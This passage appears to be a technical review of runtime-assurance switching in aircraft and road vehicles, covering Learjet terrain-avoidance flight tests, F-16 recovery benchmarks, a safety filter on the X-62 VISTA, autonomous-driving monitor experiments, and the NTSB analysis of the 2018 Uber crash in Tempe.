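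One version of the system had three escape paths: a straight climb at 15 degrees and level turns to the left and right at 60 degrees of bank. The other version added two climbing turns at 30 degrees of bank. The monitor checked whether each path would bring the aircraft within 300 feet of any mapped terrain point. It took control when all paths were blocked, with an allowance of half a second.

| Version and path flown | Runs with data | Collisions | Clearance in the other runs |
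|---|---|---|---|
| Three paths, straight climb | 4 | 3 | 39 ft |
| Three paths, level turn | 8 | 8 | none |
| Five paths, straight climb | 12 | 11 | 251 ft |
| Five paths, climbing turn | 17 | 0 | 47 to 373 ft |

In all 43 runs that tested the choice of path in the five-path version, the software chose the path that the simulations had predicted. The system hit the mountain in about half of its recoveries, but testers who had only compared its decisions with the simulator's would have passed it.

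#### Why the aircraft hit the mountain

In the straight climbs, the backup performed worse than the monitor predicted, so the claimed recoverable set was too large. The monitor predicted a constant 15-degree climb, but the Learjet lacked the thrust to maintain its speed, and the system commanded a fixed pull that did not adjust to the aircraft's weight and balance. The climb became shallower in every run, and in one it ended below 12 degrees. At 310 knots, an aircraft climbing at 12 degrees gains about 27 feet less per second than one climbing at 15, so it would use up the 300-foot allowance in about 11 seconds.

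The level turns failed for a different reason. Once all paths were blocked, the monitor chose the one with the longest predicted time to impact. Trombetta describes a run in which the left turn was already blocked at the first check, with an impact predicted after 23 seconds. The right turn was blocked by the 26th check and the straight climb by the 50th. The predicted times to impact were then 17 seconds for the climb, 10 for the right turn and 22 for the left turn, so the monitor chose the left turn.

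This rule can select the opposite path from NASA's, though the two sound similar. NASA's drone flies the path that became blocked last. That path was clear a moment ago, so the safety allowances may still protect it. In Trombetta's example, the straight climb was blocked last. The left turn had the most distant collision, but it had been blocked the longest, and the half-second allowance could not make up for that. The monitor also stopped checking the terrain once the maneuver began, so it could not correct the choice. Trombetta notes that the situation was partly artificial, because the test equipment had placed the aircraft deep in the mountains, where a real flight might have triggered a recovery earlier.

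Smaller errors used up the remaining margin. The aircraft began to respond about a quarter of a second after each command, which took half the time allowance. It sank by up to 80 feet as it rolled into the level turns, and the predictions did not account for wind.

#### Changing the backup but not the starting point

The test team also ran the five-path version from the three starting points where the three-path version had collided in 11 of 12 runs. The five-path version chose a climbing turn each time and cleared the terrain in all nine runs with data. It presumably switched no earlier than the three-path version, since it waits until two additional paths are blocked, so the improvement came from a better backup maneuver. A limiter in the Learjet's control system contributed by holding the climbing turns close to 15 degrees, and it was not active in the straight climbs.

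Trombetta also compared the flights with escape paths computed by a program that minimizes control effort. Starting from the moment of each switch, the program always found a path with 300 feet of clearance, which suggests that the aircraft could still have been saved when the system took over. But the program assumed that the aircraft could hold a 15-degree climb, which the Learjet could not do.

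The successful recoveries left little room for error, since they would have failed if they had begun more than 0.3 seconds later. F-16 pilots start to find a recovery unnecessary only when it could have begun 1.5 seconds later.

#### Sensitivity to the map and the computer

The team repeated some tests with smaller safety distances. The terrain points on the map were about 295 feet apart, so an aircraft that checked only 100 feet around itself could pass between them without detecting the mountain. In three of five runs from one starting point, the three-path version either detected no collision or detected it only after the aircraft had flown through the terrain. A shorter safety distance delays the switch and, below a certain value, can prevent it.

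The choice of path also depended on the computer's speed. Two starting points led to level turns on the testers' personal laptops but to straight climbs on the faster laptop used in flight, because the monitor checked the terrain more often there. Simulations on the slower computers had therefore tested a switch that made different decisions from the one used in flight. The flight laptop was fast enough for the design, with its slowest check taking 0.15 seconds, so computing time does not explain these collisions, although it did explain SOTER's simulated drone crashes.

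### Have MEDUSA and the return switch

Gahan's project, Have MEDUSA, flew a redesigned five-path system on the same type of Learjet. The table shows how it addressed the faults of Have ESCAPE.

| Fault in Have ESCAPE | Change in Have MEDUSA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions assumed straight and level flight | Predictions start from the aircraft's current state | Worked from climbs, dives and turns, with the largest errors in dives |
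| No terrain checks during the escape | Checks continue up to 12.5 times a second | No collisions at the highest rate |
| Fixed commands did not hold the climb angle | Same control rules in the prediction and in flight | Climb angle overshot by up to 5 degrees |
| Wind left out | Wind entered by the test crew | Aircraft still drifted with the wind in 88% of runs |

The predictions remained poor. Gahan's team triggered 120 escape maneuvers by hand and compared each flight with its 30-second prediction. The largest error exceeded 300 feet in 117 of the runs and reached 6,568 feet in the worst case. The aircraft erred toward the terrain in 54 runs and away from it in 44, and the direction was unclear in the other 22. Besides the wind, Gahan suspects a crude engine model and an automatic trim function that the team discovered only after the flights had begun.

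The system still avoided the virtual mountain in every test at 12.5 checks per second. Prediction errors grow with time, but at this rate the aircraft never needed more than 16 seconds of prediction to get clear. In one of the climbs, the error stayed below 300 feet for the first 13 seconds. Frequent checks also helped the monitor detect when the aircraft was leaving its predicted path. At 6.25 and 1.56 checks per second, some runs from the same starting conditions ended in collisions. At a ground speed of 270 knots, an aircraft travels 36 feet between checks at the highest rate and 292 feet at the lowest, while the system added a buffer of only 200 feet to the terrain. The tests used a single mountain and ran most conditions only once, so they do not establish that 12.5 checks per second is enough elsewhere.

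The team found no needless activations when flying past mountains or on a realistic low-level route. Once or twice per flight, the turn toward the terrain was briefly blocked, but the other paths remained open and the pilot kept control. All five paths were used during the tests, contrary to Trombetta's conclusion that three climbing paths should suffice.

#### Faults during and after the recovery

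At 220 knots, the Learjet could not hold a 60-degree bank without descending. The backup's rules prioritized not descending, so it reduced the bank, raised the nose and then banked again. Gahan calls this "ratcheting" and warns that it could confuse pilots into taking the wrong action. It resembles chattering, except that the backup stayed in control throughout. Gahan recommends adapting the escape maneuvers to low speeds.

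The backup also needed a pilot to advance the throttles during the escape, because the team could not use the aircraft's automatic throttle. An unconscious pilot could not have done this, so Gahan recommends automatic throttles for any system that enters service.

The return switch caused the most obvious problem. Once the aircraft was clear of the terrain, the system leveled the wings, lowered the nose and gave control back. Pilots found this smooth at low speed, but at higher speed the system lowered the nose so abruptly that the load on the aircraft dropped from 2 g to below 0.25 g. This repeatedly made the crew sick and triggered the Learjet's own safety system, which prevented the team from testing every type of handover. Gahan writes that without that safety system, the maneuver would probably have exceeded the aircraft's limits. A return that keeps the aircraft clear of the terrain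 can still violate the first requirement, to do no harm.

Pilots often took over before the system had finished returning control, because they could see that the aircraft was safe and did not want to wait. One found it hard to tell at low speed whether the system was returning control or trying another escape path. The control stick helped by vibrating until the return was complete. Gahan recommends a gentler return, a display in the pilot's line of sight and a way to override the system at any time.

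### The public F-16 benchmark

Researchers outside the Air Force cannot test the real F-16 system, so many use a public simulation. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) published a model with 16 variables in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*. Thirteen describe the aircraft and its engine, and three belong to the controller that moves the control surfaces. The model's recovery logic has no connection to the real system's code.

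The simulated recovery has four stages:

1. Wait for a short delay.
2. Roll until the wings are level.
3. Pull up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon.
4. Return control to the pilot.

The return condition is simpler than the real system's. An aircraft with its nose above the horizon will usually soon be climbing away from flat ground, but it may still be on course to hit a mountain, so the real system holds the pull until the aircraft will clear the terrain.

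In the standard starting state, the aircraft is 3,600 feet above the ground, banked at 45 degrees and pointing 72 degrees down at 540 feet per second. The dive formula gives a height loss of about 1,440 feet for a 5 g pull at constant speed. The remaining height leaves about four seconds for the delay and the roll. Other test cases vary the starting state, shift the center of gravity by up to 25% or change the aerodynamic forces and moments by 40% or more, because the model's tables are approximate and the aircraft may carry different loads.

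Heidlauf and colleagues demonstrate the violation in a simpler version of the model, in which a controller holds the aircraft at a set altitude. If the aircraft starts too far from that altitude, the controller pushes the nose down so hard that the load falls below the permitted −2 g within half a second. MEDUSA's return switch had a similar fault in flight. The falsification studies of this benchmark found that the full recovery maneuver can fail too.

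Heidlauf and colleagues leave the forward switch as a further challenge. It requires computing the edge of the recoverable set and starting the recovery there.

### A safety filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, replaced the switch with a gradual transfer of control. They tested their system, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. In each cycle, Guardrails simulates this turn from the current state and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

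command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

The constant β sets how late the backup gains influence. If β = 1, the backup contributes 5% of the command at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and all of it at h = 0, the edge of the recoverable set. Because the backup has full control there, Singletary and colleagues can prove that the modeled aircraft never leaves the set.

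In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights. Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, behind a virtual fence and within load limits of 0.2 to 4 g, first separately and then in combination. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude limits, and Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. They also describe three shortcomings:

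- **Oscillation:** When the pilot kept pushing toward an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As it neared the limit, the backup gained influence and pushed it away, which gave influence back to the pilot.
- **Overshoot:** The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, although the commanded load never did. Guardrails limited only the command, and the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.
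- **Early intervention:** Near the lower altitude limit, Guardrails began to act while the aircraft was still relatively far away.

Singletary and colleagues did not correct these faults during the tests. A steeper blending function or a stronger backup maneuver would reduce the oscillation but would also leave the pilot less control near the limit, and they considered that control a high priority. They suggest preventing the overshoots with a margin on the commanded load or a better model of the actuators. The oscillation on the full-size jet is a mild form of the chattering that earlier filters produced on a small quadrotor.

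A human gave the commands in these tests, although guardrails can also supervise an AI pilot and the VISTA can fly under one. A pilot who deliberately pushes against the limits is in some respects a harder test than a faulty learned controller, since few controllers would do so as persistently. But a neural network could cause failures that these flights did not test for, because it can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than any pilot can.

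## Switching faults found in tests of road vehicles

A car's backup controller has to cope with other traffic, which was not a factor in the ground-avoidance flights. In simulated driving tests from June 2026, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports 30 episodes in which the backup took over and the car still failed.

### Driving missions with faulty commands

The simulated car had to pass several checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted areas or using up its fuel budget. A planner acted as the advanced controller and issued high-level commands, such as a target lane and speed. The researchers corrupted these commands in three ways, which could make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or lose so much time that it could no longer finish. Some faults persisted, while others partly cleared up.

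Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps, assuming the command stays the same. It rejects the command if any step would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or make the mission impossible. The backup then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

The researchers ran 108 episodes with each type of monitor, using the same traffic and the same faults:

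| Monitor | Missions completed | Episodes with a restricted-area violation | Backup activations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, with prediction | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because its rules covered only driving safety. Its switch did not malfunction.

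The monitor that checked the current state knew the mission rules but often intervened too late to save the mission. Prediction helped only if it looked far enough ahead. The car completed 52 to 54% of its missions with a lookahead of one or two steps, compared with 72% with four steps. Longer lookaheads brought almost no further gain.

The result also held in a smaller test, with 36 episodes per method, in which a neural network trained for highway driving replaced the planner. The network completed 28% of the missions alone, 25% with the driving-safety monitor and 75% with the full monitor.

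#### Why 30 episodes still failed

The researchers sorted the 30 failures under the full monitor by several characteristics:

| Aspect | Number of episodes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 24 broke a driving-safety limit, 6 entered a restricted area |
| Planner fault | 18 persistent, 12 partly cleared up |
| Conditions | 21 had dense traffic, 18 had a difficult checkpoint layout |
| Response | 30 had an insufficient backup, 9 had late or missing detection of the mission fault |

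The numbers add up to far more than 30 because each episode appears in several rows. For example, in a single episode the monitor may detect a fault late, in dense traffic, and switch to a backup that then fails.

The researchers conclude that the main weakness was the backup's limited ability to recover, rather than fault detection. The table partly supports this. In 21 episodes the monitor detected the mission fault in time and the backup still failed, and at least 12 of those episodes also had dense traffic. A backup that can only slow down in its lane has few options when other cars surround it. Dense traffic was present in 21 of the 30 failures (70%), but that implicates traffic only if less than 70% of all 108 episodes had dense traffic.

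In the other nine episodes, a better backup might not have helped, because the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. The table doesn't show whether the monitor reacted in time to driving hazards, which matter more here because 24 of the failures broke a driving-safety limit. The monitor predicts only what the car will do under the planner's command and never simulates the backup, which is the weakness that Miller and colleagues' three-state example illustrates. Replaying the 30 episodes with an earlier switch would show how many the existing backup could have saved.

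### Small race cars

A longer lookahead did prevent collisions in Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, who tested a Simplex design on one-tenth-scale race cars. They used three advanced controllers:

- a path tracker that follows the center line of the track
- a neural network that steers from camera images and learned by imitating a path tracker
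- a gap follower that steers toward the largest opening ahead and had won a race for such cars in 2019

Twenty times a second, the monitor computes every position the car could reach within the next second if it kept the proposed command. It also predicts where the other cars will be if they hold their speed and direction. If the car could touch a wall, an obstacle or another car, the backup takes over. The monitor returns control only after the advanced controller has behaved safely for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds.

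The backup is a version of the gap follower that drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre. Musau and colleagues did not verify the backup, because they wanted to evaluate the switching logic.

They simulated each controller at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with two different numbers of opponents. Each of these 12 combinations had five one-minute runs. Added up, the results are:

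| Advanced controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex eliminated the path tracker's collisions and prevented most of the neural network's. Musau and colleagues' figures show that collisions increased for the gap follower, although they report a decrease. At 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of opponents, the gap follower never collided without Simplex. With Simplex, it collided in all ten runs, five with obstacles and five without.

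The handover or the backup must have caused these collisions, since the advanced controller was safe in the same setting. Without Simplex, the monitor's test rated about 88% of the gap follower's commands as safe. With Simplex, it rated only 17 to 18% as safe, so the backup was probably in control for most of each run. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s and may have run into a car moving at only 0.3 m/s, but that would not explain why the collisions disappeared when the gap follower's speed setting was higher. The percentages barely varied between runs, which suggests one repeatable fault rather than ten separate accidents.

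In later experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions by extending the monitor's lookahead well beyond one second. They had chosen one second because the car could stop in that time at the speeds they tested. The improvement suggests that some of the earlier switches were late, but it doesn't prove it, because the longer lookahead also put the slow backup in control much more often, and driving slowly makes collisions less likely.

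Allowing for uncertainty also reduced the time the neural network was in control. The network was in control 80% of the time when the car's exact position was known and the monitor made no allowance for errors in the car model. This fell to 45% when the monitor allowed for errors of 30% in the model's parameters. When the monitor allowed for errors of 45% and the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network was in control less than 2% of the time.

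The monitor also ran on the computer of a physical model car, without a real-time operating system. It missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines on average in every configuration, but these averages do not show whether any missed deadline delayed a critical switch.

### Rules that choose between driving features

Ordinary driver-assistance systems have a related switching problem. Cruise control may command a car to accelerate while emergency braking commands it to stop, so the car needs rules for which command reaches the brakes and engine. These systems are not Simplex architectures, because no single feature backs up all the others, but a wrong decision can still override the feature that would have prevented an accident.

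*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for switching faults in two versions of an industrial system. Both versions combined cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking, but they used different rules to choose between these features. The search varied the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the fog density.

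For every combination of a rule and a safety requirement, the search tries to lower a score from 3 to 0:

1. The score stays above 2 until the scenario triggers the rule.
2. It stays above 1 until the rule makes the car's command less safe than the one from the feature responsible for the requirement. For example, pedestrian protection may demand 80% braking while the rule passes on only 40%.
3. Below 1, the score depends on how close the car comes to breaking the requirement, and it is 0 if the car breaks it.

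In the last stage, a distance of x metres to the pedestrian gives a score of x/(x + 1). If the rule weakens the braking and the car misses the pedestrian by 3 m, the scenario scores 0.75. A miss by 1 m scores 0.5. The second stage guides the search toward dangerous overrides and away from accidents that the rules did not cause.

To confirm a failure, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues reran the scenario with only one feature active, the one responsible for the violated requirement. They counted the failure only if that feature met the requirement on its own. Testers of a Simplex system can make the same comparison by replaying a crash with the backup in control from the start.

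The table gives the average number of failures found in 12 hours, over 20 searches for each version of the score:

| What the score included | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering each rule | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Triggering each rule and approaching a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All three stages | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three versions triggered every branch of the rules, so a test suite can execute all of the switching code and still miss most of its failures. The company's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures. They had not known about any of them and agreed that the interaction between features caused them.

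#### Repairing the rules automatically

Two years later, the team's *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) presented a method for repairing such rules. It describes a car that follows a faster car past a 50 km/h speed-limit sign. The system checked its rules in a fixed order. The cruise-control rule came first and applied whenever the car ahead was faster, so the system never reached the speed-limit rule. The repair corrected this wrong priority by putting the speed-limit rule first. It also corrected a late switch by making that rule take effect further from the sign, which gave the car time to slow down.

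The method runs a set of tests and identifies the rules that were in force when a test failed, giving more weight to severe failures. It then changes a threshold, a comparison or the order of the rules, and repeats the tests. It archives changes that make some failures less severe, so it can build on partial repairs.

The first system came with nine tests, four of which failed, and the second came with seven, two of which failed. In 20 attempts on each system, the method always found rules that passed every test, taking an average of 5 hours for one system and 11 for the other. A random search that could also make several changes at once succeeded within 16 hours in 12 attempts on the first system and 5 on the second.

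Rules that pass nine tests can still be unsafe because a new threshold can cause a failure that none of the tests covers, so engineers should repeat the search for failures after each repair. The method also cannot add a missing rule. When asked how they would fix the failures, the company's engineers had mostly suggested new rules, but after seeing the automatic repairs, they agreed that changing existing rules was better because long lists of rules are hard to maintain.

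Cars that each work correctly on their own can also conflict with one another. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) search for scenarios, kept as simple as possible, in which several automated vehicles affect one another. They report dangerous situations that tests of a single automated vehicle miss. For example, a backup that brakes safely in front of a simulated human driver might cause trouble in front of another automated car that reacts differently.

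### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

The vehicle was not a Simplex system, because it had no automatic backup controller. If the driving system could not handle an emergency, the person in the driver's seat was supposed to notice and take over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following timeline:

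| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The pedestrian is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
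| 0.2 s | 40 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator had been looking down toward her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

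#### Where the time went

The system recognized the danger only after most of the available time had passed. Whenever it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and assumed that she was standing still or moving along the neighboring lane, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² per second. With these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, so at the recorded speeds it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The system recognized the emergency a second after that point and then waited another second.

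Uber had added this one-second wait, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. During the wait, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could intervene. But the system did not alert the operator that the wait had begun.

The rules for braking after the wait made matters worse. The system defined an emergency as a situation in which braking at full permitted strength could not prevent a collision. Once the wait ended, it would brake that hard only if doing so could now prevent the collision. Because the car had come closer without emergency braking, this was possible only if the hazard had eased, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back. If the hazard persisted, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. A simulated test with an obstacle that stayed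 in the car's path could have exposed this flaw.

Simple calculations show how much earlier braking could have achieved. When the system recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, again judging by the recorded speeds. The table assumes that emergency braking begins at that moment:

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s² per second | 35 mph |
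| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s² per second | 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, about what police determined the car could achieve | Stops just before it |

Removing the wait would therefore have helped little without also changing the braking limits. Those limits kept the ride smooth, but in an emergency they held the system's braking far below what the car's brakes could deliver.

A delay for confirming an alarm reduces the recovery margin just as slow software or slow brakes do. Designers can compensate by switching earlier, but earlier predictions are less certain and may bring back the false alarms the delay was meant to prevent. The F-16's ground-avoidance system also intervenes late, but it is designed to act while a full-strength recovery can still succeed. Uber's system waited even though the response it was permitted to make was already too weak, and it did not make that response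 after the wait.

#### The disabled emergency brake

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities had removed a layer of protection.

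After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second wait, let the system brake even if a collision was unavoidable, and let braking increase four times as fast. The updated system kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the system would have recognized the pedestrian from 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Most of that gain must have come from better recognition, because removing the wait could save only one second.

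Uber also reported that the changes had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But it had resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, while the Tempe vehicle could drive at up to 45 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance, so its system has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake. This result may not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash.
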